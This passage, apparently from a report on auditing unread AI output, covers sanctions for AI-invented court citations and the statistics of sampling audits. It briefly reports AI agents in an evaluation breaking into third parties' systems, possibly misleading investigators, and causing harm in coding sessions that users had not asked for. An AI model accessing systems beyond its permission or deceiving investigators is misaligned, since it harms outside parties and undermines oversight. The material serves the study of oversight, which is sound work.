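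GPT-5.6 Sol had also supplied about 5% of the agents in the attack, and METR could not rule out that its analysis agents were misleading the investigators. METR believes that human researchers with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that the investigation could not have been done in six days without AI. Its account of unread output therefore rests partly on more output that nobody could read in full. METR is unusually frank about this. The main facts, such as the number of messages, depend less on the AI analysis than the descriptions of what individual agents were thinking do.

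Hugging Face suffered much of the immediate harm, although it had no part in the evaluation. Axios reports that the agents also got into systems belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and a user of another service.

### Why the cases give no rate

These failures all became public because somebody noticed them. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) gives reasons why even court records miss many invented citations. Some go unnoticed, and judges don't mention every one they find. Most American decisions also come from state trial courts, whose rulings seldom appear in the databases researchers search.

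The number of British cases depends heavily on who is counting. Charlotin had 59 in June 2026. By October, Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) had 100, including suspected ones. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases from 2026 in England and Wales with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems, according to Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026).

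A rising count doesn't prove that the problem is growing. Suppose lawyers file 10,000 briefs with invented citations every year and courts record 5% of them, or 500. If opposing lawyers start running every citation through a checking program, the recorded share might double, and the database would gain 1,000 entries a year even though lawyers were no more careless than before. The recent fall that Keckley reports could mean that lawyers have started checking their citations, or that judges have grown tired of writing about invented ones.

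A bigger obstacle is that no court counts the AI-assisted filings that nobody read, including those that happened to be correct. That count is needed to work out how often unread filings cause harm. An invented citation also doesn't prove that the whole brief went unread, since one of the Kansas lawyers had read his and still missed the errors.

The cases also over-represent invented citations, because anyone with access to a legal database can show in minutes that a decision doesn't exist. It takes far longer to show that a real decision doesn't support the argument, and a weak paragraph in an internal memo may never reach a reader who is looking for faults. The cases show that unread output does harm, sometimes to people who had no chance to read it first, but an organisation can't use them to estimate how many of its own unread reports are faulty.

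### Whether the signer or the organisation pays

Nobody seems to have counted how often courts punish the person who signed and how often the organisation behind them. In the American data, signers seem to be punished more often, mainly because many have no organisation behind them. Of the 1,492 US entries in Charlotin's database in October 2026, Vaquill counted 885 from people representing themselves.

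Many of the lawyers work alone too. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn examined 114 American cases involving lawyers up to October 2025. Half of the 129 firms and public offices involved were one-lawyer practices, and another 40% had 2 to 25 lawyers. If half of the 587 lawyer entries in the later count also involve solo practitioners, the signer and the organisation are the same person in roughly four out of five US entries.

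Workload is still relevant. Pfefferkorn describes small practices with heavy caseloads and little support, for which AI tools must be very appealing. But any fine a judge imposes still falls on the lawyer or the firm.

Even when a larger organisation is involved, courts still tend to begin with the people named on the document. Morgan & Morgan supplied the AI tool in the Wyoming case, but the court fined three individuals a total of $5,000. In Arizona, a lawyer who alone had signed a faulty brief blamed the contract lawyer who drafted it and the junior lawyer who was supposed to supervise the drafting. The judge quickly rejected this argument and sanctioned the signer, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. An appeals court in the District of Columbia wrote that "every firm attorney who signed the brief bears some responsibility", although one of its judges urged a narrower reading,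 as ComplexDiscovery reports.

Rule 11 is stricter with firms than this pattern suggests. In 1989 the US Supreme Court held that judges could use the rule only against the individual signer. A 1993 amendment reversed that, and a firm now shares responsibility for its lawyers' violations unless the circumstances are exceptional. Some courts do hold firms responsible. The judge in *Mata* included the firm in the fine, and Loudon (2026) reports in *Attorney, law firm sanctioned for AI mistakes in court filing* that a New York state appeals court imposed $10,500 in sanctions on a lawyer and his firm. A federal appeals court required another firm to file certifications for two years.

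Courts have also begun to scrutinize supervisors who did not write the faulty text. In April 2026 a federal judge in California fined a lawyer mainly for failing to supervise a colleague, which Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer in AI Misuse Case Fined Over Subordinate Supervision* (2026) describes as apparently rare. In a decision quoted in EDRM's *Supervisory Duties vis-à-vis “Hallucinated” Citations* (2026), the court considered a firm's "institutional culture" and expected supervising lawyers to read every pleading and check its citations. Holding supervisors responsible puts pressure on the right people, but it also adds to the reading that lawyers must find time for.

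The organisation usually pays for unchecked text, except in court filings, where an employee who signs without reading risks her own money and career. Deloitte refunded part of its fee because the government had a contract with the firm, and Air Canada compensated the passenger because he had bought his ticket from the airline. When an employee approves a faulty client report unread, her employer normally bears the financial loss, whatever happens to her inside the company.

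## Auditing by sample: what reading a few outputs can prove

A sampling audit can show how often unread output is faulty, which a collection of failures can't. A reviewer picks outputs at random, reads them carefully and uses the result to judge the rest.

The calculations below assume that every output is equally likely to be selected and that the reader notices every fault in the outputs she reads. In practice, reviewers miss many faults, and faults often occur in clusters, so these figures are a best case.

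### The chance of finding at least one fault

Let p be the fault rate. A randomly chosen output is then sound with probability 1 − p. If the reader picks n outputs independently, the chance that all of them are sound is 1 − p multiplied by itself n times. In every other case she finds at least one fault, so:

chance of finding at least one fault = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 5% of a system's reports are faulty, a team that reads ten of them has a 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, chance of finding at least one faulty report. A team that finds nothing wrong has therefore learned little, since about six teams in ten would get the same result from that system.

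To find how many readings give a chosen chance D of finding a fault, set the formula equal to D and solve for n:

n = ln(1 − D) ÷ ln(1 − p)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and n is rounded up. For a 90% chance of finding at least one fault when the fault rate is 5%, n is ln 0.1 ÷ ln 0.95 = 44.9, so 45 outputs have to be read. Bodkin and colleagues give the figures for 5%, 10% and 25% in their proposal for testing how well researchers understand their own work. The last two rows extend the calculation to rarer faults.

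| Fault rate | Readings for a 50% chance | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,302 | 4,603 |

Reading a small sample can expose a system that fails often. If a quarter of the outputs are bad, reading nine will probably turn up at least one of them. Raising the chance of finding one from 90% to 99% only doubles the reading. Rare faults take much more reading, because each time the fault rate falls by a factor of ten, the reader needs about ten times as many outputs to have the same chance of finding one.

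### Why the size of the whole hardly matters

The total number of outputs doesn't appear in the formula because the chance that the next output sampled is faulty depends on the share of faulty outputs. That share can be 5% whether there are ten thousand outputs or ten million.

The formula ignores the fact that a reader doesn't normally pick the same report twice. Each sound report she sets aside therefore leaves a slightly higher share of faulty ones in the pile. If 50 of 1,000 reports are faulty, reading 45 gives her a 90.6% chance of finding at least one, instead of the formula's 90.1%. The correction becomes large only when she reads much of the pile. If 5 of 100 reports are faulty, reading 45 gives her a 95% chance.

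Financial auditors work on the same basis. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022), the Irish edition of ISA 530, the international standard on audit sampling, describes the effect of population size on sample size as negligible for large populations.

This makes "we check 5% of everything" a poor policy. In an office that produces 200 reports, 5% is ten reports, and reading ten gives only about a 40% chance of finding a fault that affects one report in twenty. At a service that sends a million messages, 5% is 50,000, over a thousand times as many as are needed to detect the same fault rate. It is better to decide what fault rate would be unacceptable, then calculate how many outputs to read.

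### What a clean sample rules out

When the reader finds nothing wrong, the fault rate could be zero, or she could have been lucky. To see how high the rate could still be, take the one at which a clean sample would have a probability of just 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. So n × p is about 3, and the highest fault rate that remains plausible is about 3/n. Statisticians call 3/n the upper 95% confidence bound, and they call the shortcut the rule of three.

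*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule of three to surgeons reading about operations with no reported complications, for samples of more than 30 patients. A surgeon with no disasters in 100 operations can't rule out a risk of 3%. Jose (2017), in *Rules of Three and Five*, applies the rule to manufactured goods, where 30 tests without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of 10%. The exact bound is 9.5%, so the rule is slightly cautious.

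A clean sample of 30 would be unlikely if more than about 10% of the outputs were bad. The 10% is an upper bound on the share of bad outputs, not an estimate of it.

### A million messages a day

Suppose a company's AI system sends customers a million messages a day. Staff read 300 of them, chosen at random, and find nothing wrong. By the rule of three, the fault rate may still be about 1%, or 10,000 faulty messages a day.

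The true number could be much lower, but the staff can't tell. If 0.1% of messages were faulty, 1,000 customers would get a bad one every day, and the staff would still find nothing on about three days out of four.

To rule out a fault rate of one in 100,000, which is ten bad messages a day, reviewers would have to read about 300,000 messages and find no faults. If the average message has 100 words, that is 30 million words, or a day's work for nearly 350 people at the reading pace used earlier. The original 300 messages take one person about two hours.

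The staff can spread that reading over many days. At 300 messages a day, they will have read 9,000 after 30 clean days, and the bound will have fallen to about one in 3,000. They would reach 300,000 in 1,000 days. But they can only add the days together if the system stays the same, and few companies will run the same model with the same instructions for nearly three years. After a major update, the old readings are weak evidence about the new system, so the count has to start again. For fast-changing AI products, these restarts probably limit what sampling can prove more than the daily work of reading does.

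### Accepting or rejecting a batch

Manufacturers faced a similar problem long before AI, because testing every part costs too much and some tests destroy the part. In acceptance sampling, a buyer tests a few items from each batch and uses a rule fixed in advance to accept or reject the whole batch.

Suppose a buyer tests 80 bolts from each batch and accepts the batch if no more than two are defective. The binomial formula gives the chance of each possible number of defects. Under this rule, the buyer accepts 95% of batches in which 1% of the bolts are defective, 23% of those with 5% defective, and about 1% of those with 10% defective.

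Allowing two defects protects good suppliers, because a small sample with no allowance would often reject their batches. A buyer who tested 45 bolts and demanded no defects would reject 36% of the batches with a defect rate of only 1%.

A retailer with 10,000 AI-written product descriptions could use the same plan. Its staff would read 80 and publish the batch if at most two were faulty. Otherwise, they would read all of them or have the batch rewritten. They would still need to correct any faulty descriptions they found, and an accepted batch would usually contain other, undetected ones, about 100 at a 1% fault rate.

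### How auditors sample invoices

Financial auditors mostly sample to find out whether a company's internal controls work. GAO (2026), the audit office of the US Congress, sets out the steps in its *Financial Audit Manual*. The auditor first defines a deviation, such as an invoice that no authorised person approved and initialled. She then chooses a tolerable rate, typically 5%, and draws 45 items at random, the same number as in the table above. If she finds no deviations, she can conclude with 90% confidence that the true rate is below 5%.

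GAO accepts 90% confidence because auditors usually have other evidence, such as interviews and direct observation. Someone whose only evidence about AI output is the sample should probably require a higher confidence level.

In GAO's example, a deviation is a missing approval. An auditor who tested the 40-page market report this way would record no deviation if the manager had approved it without reading it, and would have to read the report to learn about its text.

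Some auditing practices would suit AI output. Under ISA 530, an auditor who can't examine a selected item, because the document is lost, for example, must count it as a deviation unless she can do another suitable check. A company that can't retrieve a selected chat log should do the same. For statistical samples, the standard also rules out haphazard selection, in which people pick items without any system. It discourages picking a run of consecutive items, so reading the first 300 messages on a Monday morning is a poor substitute for reading 300 chosen at random.

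(The UK edition has itself become an example of unread output. The web page for FRC's *ISA (UK) 530* (2025), from Britain's audit regulator, carries a notice that an AI tool converted the text from a PDF and that no human verified the result. The table on sample sizes breaks off after its column headings and gives way to unrelated ones such as "Principal risks and uncertainties". The official PDF remains the authoritative version.)

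An auditor who finds one deviation in a sample of 45 cannot read another 33 items and then use the row of GAO's table that allows one deviation in 78. That row applies only if she chose a sample of 78 at the start. Extending the sample after finding a deviation gives a bad process a second chance to pass. If the true deviation rate is 5%, this raises the chance of wrongly passing the process from about 10% to 14%.

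### Reading until the evidence suffices

Election officials can keep extending a sample without this problem by using a risk-limiting audit. They draw paper ballots at random and check them until the evidence for the reported winner is strong enough. If it never is, they count every ballot by hand.

In one version, officials auditing a two-candidate race start with a score of 1. If the reported winner has 60% of the vote, each ballot for the winner multiplies the score by 1.2 (0.6 ÷ 0.5), and each ballot for the loser multiplies it by 0.8 (0.4 ÷ 0.5). After seven ballots for the winner and three for the loser, the score is about 1.8. The officials may stop when it reaches 20.

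If the race was a tie, each ballot is equally likely to raise or lower the score by a fifth, so on average the score stays at 1. A score that averages 1 and can't fall below zero has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however long the officials continue. If the reported winner actually lost, the chance is even smaller, so the risk of confirming a wrong result is at most 5%.

The officials need to read more ballots when the race is closer. With a true share of 60%, they need about 150 ballots on average. With a reported and true share of 52%, they need about 3,700.

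The same method works for messages. To show that fewer than 1% are faulty, when the company expects about 0.2%, a reader could multiply her score by 0.998 ÷ 0.99 for each sound message and by 0.002 ÷ 0.01, or 0.2, for each faulty one. She would reach 20 after 373 sound messages in a row, compared with about 300 for a sample of fixed size. In return, she could continue after finding a fault without weakening the guarantee, which a fixed sample doesn't allow. Each fault would add about 200 readings. For a company that samples its output every day, this method seems better than the auditor's fixed sample. Like the election officials, the company would have to decide in advance what happens if the score never reaches 20.

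### Documents that no lawyer has read

Legal discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side hands over relevant documents, is the closest precedent for sampling unread text. Large cases involve millions of documents, so lawyers use search terms or software to choose which ones a person should read. They call the remaining documents the null set, and the share of those that are relevant the elusion rate.

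In *City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc* (2018), a case about the price of a drug for infants with seizures, the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois had to decide whether the drug company should test its null set, the documents its search had not returned. The plaintiffs wanted a random sample with 95% confidence and a margin of error of two percentage points. The company objected to the cost but offered no evidence of it. The judge found the sample reasonable and proportionate, reasoning that any search misses some relevant documents and only the number is unknown.

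The usual formula gives a sample size of about 2,400 documents (1.96² × 0.25 ÷ 0.02²). If 24 of them were relevant, the elusion rate would be 1%, and a null set of a million documents would contain about 10,000 relevant documents that the search had missed.

Whether missing 10,000 relevant documents is acceptable depends on how many the search found. If it found 90,000, it caught 90% of the total, but if it found 10,000, it caught only half. The elusion rate, the share of discarded documents that are relevant, is 1% in both cases. For this reason, ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* argues that lawyers should also sample the documents that people have already reviewed.

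A court order in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018) follows this approach. Where a party uses software to narrow the search, a lawyer who knows the case reviews a sample of 3,000 documents: 500 that the first review marked relevant, 500 that human reviewers marked irrelevant, and 2,000 that the software excluded before anyone read them. The lawyer isn't told which group a document came from, so she can't favor her colleagues' decisions.

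The order requires a similar test even if people did all the reading, a requirement that was once unusual. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (2026) says that parties rarely questioned manual review because everyone understood how it worked, and that the opacity of newer software did much to increase the demand for proof. But the experiments on reviewers give little reason to exempt people from the test.

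### Reading more where faults are likely or costly

The chicken case uses a stratified sample, in which the auditor divides the population into groups and samples each one separately. This lets her read more where faults are more likely or would do more harm. But she can't simply add up the results, because some groups are over-represented.

Suppose 50,000 of the million daily messages concern medical questions and the rest are routine. Staff read 300 from each group and find six faulty medical messages and three faulty routine ones. Pooling the two samples gives 9 faults in 600 readings, or 1.5%, which is too high an estimate of the overall fault rate because half the readings were of medical messages, which make up only 5% of the total.

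The correction is to count each reading for as many messages as it represents. A medical message in the sample stands for 50,000 ÷ 300, or about 167 messages, and a routine one stands for about 3,167. The estimate is then:

(6 × 167) + (3 × 3,167) ≈ 10,500 faulty messages, or 1.05%

The general rule is to count each fault found as one divided by its message's chance of selection. A faulty message with a one in 167 chance counts as 167 if selected and zero if not, so on average it counts as one. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning that its average across many samples equals the true number of faults. It can still be far off on any one day. Finding a single extra fault among the routine messages would have raised the estimate by over 3,000.

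The order in the chicken case prescribes the same step. Suppose the first review marked 100,000 documents as relevant and 100,000 as irrelevant, and the software excluded another 800,000. The lawyer finds 450 relevant documents in a sample of 500 from the first group, 10 in a sample of 500 from the second and 20 in a sample of 2,000 from the third. Scaled up to the full groups, that is 90,000, 2,000 and 8,000 relevant documents, so the review found an estimated 90% of the relevant material. According to the order, an estimate of 70% to 80% is consistent with a good review, but the parties must also consider how important the missed documents are.

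Auditors can also make some items more likely to be selected than others. In monetary unit sampling, which ISA 530 describes, every dollar has the same chance of selection, so an invoice for $10,000 is a hundred times as likely to come up as one for $100. A company could weight its AI messages by the amount of money promised in each, or by a risk score from an automated filter.

Filtering first can greatly reduce the reading needed. If 1,000 of the million messages are faulty and a filter flags 10,000 messages, including 500 of the faulty ones, then 5% of the flagged messages are faulty. Reading 45 of those at random gives a 90% chance of finding a fault. A random sample of all the messages would need 2,302 readings for the same chance.

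But auditors can't infer anything about the other 990,000 messages from a clean result on the flagged ones. Reweighting can't correct for messages that had no chance of selection, so auditors also have to read some that look safe. Bodkin and colleagues propose that auditors choose many cases for their importance or for warning signs, but pick some at random or by stratified sampling across departments to follow trends. An auditor who picks cases by instinct may well find more faults than she would in a random sample, but she can't turn her count into a fault rate.

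### What companies disclose about their samples

A claim that people "regularly check samples" of AI output means little without four numbers: how many outputs there were, how many of them people read, how many of those were faulty, and how likely each output was to be selected. Outsiders don't always get these numbers, even in court.

*Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (Toal, Chepiga and Gotler, 2026) describes *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, in which subscribers accused LinkedIn of monopolising its market. LinkedIn used a generative AI tool to make the final decision on which documents were relevant, while people checked samples from each category. The tool's target population was about 204,000 documents. The plaintiffs asked for elusion estimates, the error rate and the number of human reviewers. In July 2026 the court refused to order disclosure because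 LinkedIn had met the disclosure rules agreed in the case and the plaintiffs had not identified a specific deficiency.

That puts the plaintiffs in a difficult position, since the elusion estimate is one of the main ways to find a deficiency. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal Magistrate Judge Treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR Workflow as TAR* points out that the order sets no precedent and depends on the facts of the case. A day later, a court in the same district went further and ordered a company to hand over a random sample of the training documents its reviewers had tagged as irrelevant, according to Paul Hastings' *When the AI Is the Reviewer*. In *James v. Cerebras Systems*, the two sides agreed to exchange their prompts, validation figures and elusion rates, as Minerva26's *LinkedIn and the Limits of AI Transparency in Discovery* (2026) reports.

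Those disclosures go to the opposing side in a lawsuit, not to the public. Bodkin and colleagues list the figures that two AI developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, have published about automated research, including productivity, task success and how often people intervene. The list doesn't include a fault rate from a random sample of ordinary output. Such a figure may exist elsewhere, but an outsider can't calculate even the simple 3/n bound from the listed measures.

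## Where auditing by sample fails

A company that disclosed all four numbers could still badly misjudge its own output, because the sampling formulas describe a best case. The formulas also estimate only how often outputs are faulty, and a customer may care more about how bad the worst one is.

### Readers who miss faults

If 1% of outputs are faulty, a reader who notices every fault needs to read 299 outputs to have a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty one. A reader who notices only a fraction d of the faults she reads needs to read about 1/d times as many for the same chance. Anthropic's testers noticed 13.6% of dangerous commands, and at that rate she would need to read about 2,200 outputs.

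A clean sample also proves less. The rule of three becomes 3/(n × d).

| Reader | Detection rate | Readings for a 95% chance at a 1% fault rate | Upper bound after 300 clean readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 299 | 1% |
| *EduPanel* experts | 44% | about 680 | 2.3% |
| Biro's physicians | 33% | about 900 | 3% |
| Anthropic's testers | 13.6% | about 2,200 | 7.4% |

At the testers' rate, a company that read 300 of its million daily messages and found nothing wrong could still be sending over 70,000 faulty ones a day.

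The best reply is to measure d, the chance that a reader catches a fault, and adjust for it, as vets do with imperfect tests. *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* lists formulas for how many animals to test for a disease, and all of them allow for a test that misses some infected animals. One method also allows for false positives by setting a cut-off number of positive results. This method would suit audits in which readers sometimes object to sound text.

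To measure d, a company has to plant faults, and a small trial gives only a rough estimate. If its readers catch 10 of 20 planted faults, their true detection rate could be anywhere from about 27% to 73%, so they might need between 1.4 and 3.7 times as many readings as a perfect reader. The trial will probably also overstate their detection rate, because people notice a larger share of faults when faults are common. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) uses partial human audits to estimate how accurate AI models are, but acknowledges that it doesn't fully model the human checkers' errors.

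Adding readers helps only if their judgments are combined in the right way. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that the consensus of several people usually missed less than one person did, except when only 10% of items were positive and individuals already missed more than half of them. When readers notice faults independently and each misses more than half, a majority of them will miss even more. For example, if three readers each notice 44% of faults, a majority will notice only 41%, but at least one will notice 82%. For rare faults, it is therefore better to act on any single objection. But if each reader also objects to 10% of sound outputs, at least one of the three will object to 27% of them.

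Reading more doesn't help with faults that a reader can't recognise. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who inspects 8 of a company's 20 data controls each year and notices 80% of the deficiencies in those she inspects. She has a 32% chance of catching a given deficiency in one year and a 69% chance over three. At the testers' rate, the three-year figure would be 15%. Both three-year figures assume that each audit has an independent chance of catching the deficiency, but an auditor who doesn't know the law that a control breaks will miss the problem every year. Similarly, a reader with a 50% detection rate could be noticing every spelling mistake but no wrong dosages.

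### Faults that come in groups

If the template for a company's refund emails gives the wrong deadline, every email based on it has the same error, and an auditor who has read one learns almost nothing from reading nineteen more.

Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of outputs the auditor reads from each group, and ρ is the correlation within groups, the share of the variation in faults that comes from differences between groups. ρ is 0 if outputs in the same group are no more alike than any others, and 1 if every group is either entirely sound or entirely faulty. Dividing the number of readings by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent readings.

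For groups of 20 outputs with a correlation of 0.5 within each group, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5. Three hundred readings then give about as much information as 29 independent ones, and the upper bound on the error rate after a sample with no errors rises from 1% to about 10%.

A correlation of 0.5 may be too pessimistic. In *Who Gets Named*, Żatuchin (2026) put 120 questions about finding an estate agent, car salesperson or insurance broker to four AI models, five times each, giving 20 answers per question. Answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.258 in whether they named a particular person. The design effect was 5.9, so the 2,400 answers were equivalent to only 407 independent ones. Naming somebody isn't a fault, but if faults clustered as strongly, 300 readings would be equivalent to about 51 independent ones, and the bound would be about 6%.

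Clustering adds less uncertainty when the auditor finds enough faults to estimate a rate. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the margin of error grows with the square root of the design effect, so a design effect of 1.5 widens it by about 22%. The same design effect raises the upper bound from a clean sample by the full 50%, because that bound is inversely proportional to the number of readings. A clean sample also can't show how clustered the faults are, so the auditor has to take ρ from earlier audits that found faults.

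Auditors can easily fix this by reading one output from each of 300 groups. The design effect then falls to 1, because m counts only the outputs read from each group, not the size of the group. A simple random draw from a million messages comes close to this as long as no single group is very large. Auditors depart from random draws for convenience, much as vets test many animals on one farm to avoid driving to hundreds of farms. A message from a long customer chat may make sense only beside the rest of the chat, and an auditor who has read the whole chat is tempted to audit all of it.

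### Rare outputs that do most of the harm

If a day's million messages contain 10,000 faults that cost $2 each and ten that cost $500,000 each, those ten account for 99.6% of the loss. An auditor who reads 300 messages at random has a 0.3% chance of drawing any of them. She will probably find a few of the cheap faults and report a fault rate of about 1%, which is correct but gives almost no information about the loss.

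Tests before release have the same problem. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that test sets usually contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. Observing rare behaviour directly can take an enormous sample. For *PosteriorBench* (2026), researchers had a small model generate 50 million responses to each of 20 prompts, a billion in all, and labelled them for seven behaviours, such as using a profane word or a Chinese character. Software can search for those behaviours, but a person who spent ten seconds on each response would need about 1,850 working years.

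Jones and colleagues propose forecasting rare failures instead of waiting for them. For each test query, they estimate the probability that it produces a particular harmful answer, which may be one in 10,000 even if the model refuses on the first try. They take the ten queries with the highest probabilities, fit a line relating those probabilities (on a transformed scale) to how rare such queries are, and extend the line to predict the worst query in a much larger set. In tests involving dangerous chemicals and biological substances, the forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time. The forecasts are useful as a warning, but developers have to specify the harmful answer in advance, so the method can't find a kind of fault nobody has thought of.

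For ordinary output, the usual answer is to sort messages by stakes and read all of the highest-stakes ones. If 2,000 of the million messages mention a drug dose and average 100 words, reading them takes two or three people a day. *Counting the Bandages* gives an economic argument for sorting. In one of its examples, checking stops being worthwhile once fewer than about 0.85% of drafts are defective, and a worker who weighs the costs correctly will let defects through at about that rate whether the model gets 2% or 20% of its drafts wrong. If a missed defect costs a hundred times as much, she should accept only about a hundredth of that rate. A single checking rule will therefore be too strict for routine drafts, too lax for dangerous ones, or both.

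*Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that the order in which outputs are reviewed should depend not only on risk but also on what a review costs and whether the reviewer can do anything about an error. The evidence for this is thin so far. When reviewers could check 20% of outputs, ranking by risk alone did about as well on one of the paper's measures, and the fuller ranking's advantage on another depended on the benchmark's assumptions about which errors people can act on.

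Reading every message in a class removes sampling error, but reviewers still miss faults, and the sorting software can classify a dangerous message as routine.

### Faults that appear only across outputs

A reader who judges outputs one at a time can't find a pattern that appears only across many of them. In Żatuchin's study, Grok named an individual in 38% of its answers and Gemini in 9%. No single answer is wrong for naming an estate agent or for leaving one out, but an agent's livelihood may depend on how often models name them.

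To look for a slant, an auditor can instead sample matched pairs of outputs that differ in only one respect, such as the customer's name or language. Żatuchin compared nine questions in English with exact translations into the local language. The models named an individual in 37% of the English answers and 16% of the local-language answers. Even with 180 answers in each group, the gap could still be due to chance after correction for clustering (p = 0.074). If these answers were as clustered as the rest, each group of 180 provided only about as much information as 30 independent answers.

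If the answers are independent, an auditor would need about 64 in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a gap that large. Detecting a slant of 52% against 48% would take about 2,450 in each group. A slant that small could still affect many people if the system answers millions of questions.

Other faults are spread over a long task. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014), a mathematical study of inspectors and the people they inspect, gives the example of somebody who steals nuclear material in small amounts until there is enough for a bomb. In an agent's log, a milder version could be copying customer records to a temporary folder at step 40 and publishing the folder at step 160. Each step may look harmless to someone who hasn't seen the other.

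An auditor who reads 1% of all steps at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance of seeing two particular steps from the same session. If she instead reads 1% of sessions in full, her chance is 1 in 100 for about the same amount of reading. Anthropic used whole sessions when it compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. A model graded the harm in each of a set of sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. These aren't rates for ordinary use, because the sessions weren't a random sample.

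Reading whole sessions conflicts with the remedy for clustering, which is to spread the readings thinly. Three sessions of 100 steps each take as much reading as 300 scattered steps but cover only three sessions. An auditor who wants to know both how often steps are faulty and whether whole tasks go wrong needs two samples, one of scattered steps and one of whole sessions. The second can take a long time to read, since one person needs nearly nine days to read a session of a million tokens.

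### A system that changes after the sample

A sample is evidence only about the system that produced it, and that system may have been replaced by the time the results come out. Anthropic commissioned a comparison of how well Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex resist hidden malicious instructions. According to a footnote, the results could change because OpenAI had released a new version of the relevant Codex feature a week earlier.

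Users' behavior also changes, and no version number shows when. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that automatically approves some shell commands, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. An audit from that spring would describe users who saw more approval prompts than users did in June.

Sometimes an audit tests a different system from the one customers use. Żatuchin studied answers based on web searches, but the first 600 calls to OpenAI's model went through an interface that did not support web search for that model. Żatuchin noticed and collected all 600 again, but an auditor who missed the error could have reported on a product that no customer had used.

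Correcting the errors an audit finds also changes the system, so the measured error rate may no longer apply. *Delegation Intelligence in Deep Search* (2026) describes a test set whose builders had people check a sample and removed the items the checkers rejected. According to the paper, the published defect rate describes the set before those removals, and measuring the final set would take a fresh sample. If an auditor finds three faulty messages in a sample of 300 from a million and corrects only those, thousands of others probably remain. Fixing the template that produced them may remove nearly all of them, and the old rate would then be much too high.

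The best reply is to spread the reading over time. Suppose a company's staff can read 300 messages a month, and an update on the second day raises the fault rate from 0.1% to 2%. If they do all their reading on the first of the month, the company sends out about 580,000 faulty messages before the next reading. If they read ten a day, they have an 18% chance of seeing a new fault each day and will find one after five or six days on average, when about 110,000 faulty messages have gone out. Finding one fault is a good reason to read more that afternoon, though it doesn't prove that the rate has risen.

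### Selection that people can predict

Auditors often sample whatever is easiest to reach. For *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), one of the researchers checked an AI model's labels by reading the first rows of each file. One file was sorted by category, so the check covered only one category. In another, 22.7% of the rows checked were genuine cases, compared with 8.1% of the whole sample. The paper discloses both problems. Shuffling the rows first would have remedied them.

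The problem is worse when somebody benefits from knowing what the auditor will read, such as an employee who approves AI text unread or a contractor who supplies it. In a simple inspection game, an inspector can visit on only one of two days, and a cheat loses as much if caught as he gains if he succeeds. If she always comes on the first day, he cheats on the second, and if she always comes on the second, he cheats on the first. By von Stengel's formula, she should come on the first day with probability one third and otherwise on the second. Whichever day the cheat then plans to use, his average gain is only a third of what it was when he could predict her visit.

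The inspector does even better if she can publicly commit to a random schedule, because the cheat then obeys the rules for as long as she has visits left. *Audit Games* (2013), which models a hospital checking whether its staff misuse patient records, argues that an audit policy should still work when everybody knows it. Only the result of each draw has to stay secret. But a limited number of visits can run out, so it is safer to give every output its own fixed chance of selection.

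A field experiment in Chile supports the theory. Every September, Chile bans the sale of hake, an overfished species. In *Slippery Fish*, Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak (2022) randomly varied whether inspectors visited street markets on a predictable schedule, and sent disguised shoppers to try to buy the fish. Predictable visits reduced hake availability by 6 percentage points, though that effect could be due to chance. Unpredictable visits reduced it by 19 points, and the difference between the two was statistically significant (p = 0.036).

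The vendors also learned what inspectors looked for. Some hid the fish in coolers, and others put it on ice and claimed to have caught it in August. The researchers conclude that frequent visits backfired by teaching vendors these tricks faster, but the difference between frequent and infrequent visits was not statistically significant (p = 0.28). Staff could similarly learn that an auditor opens only the summary.

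*The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits* (Advani, Elming and Shaw, 2023) covers random audits of more than 53,000 British tax returns. Audits raised the tax that people reported for five years afterwards, and this change in reporting produced 60–65% of the audits' revenue. But only people whose returns contained errors responded. *Behavioral responses to taxpayer audits*, also based on random British audits, found that taxpayers judged compliant by auditors became less compliant later. They may have learned that an audit was less thorough than they had feared. If so, an auditor who misses most faults could weaken the deterrent effect of audits each time she clears someone.

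Audits of AI text may deter careless approval less than they seem to. Suppose an employee approves 250 AI outputs a month without reading them, and an auditor reads a random 2%, or about five. A sound output looks the same whether or not the employee read it, so the audit can expose the employee only if the sample includes a faulty one. If 2% of the outputs are faulty, that happens in about one month in ten, and the auditor still has to notice the fault.

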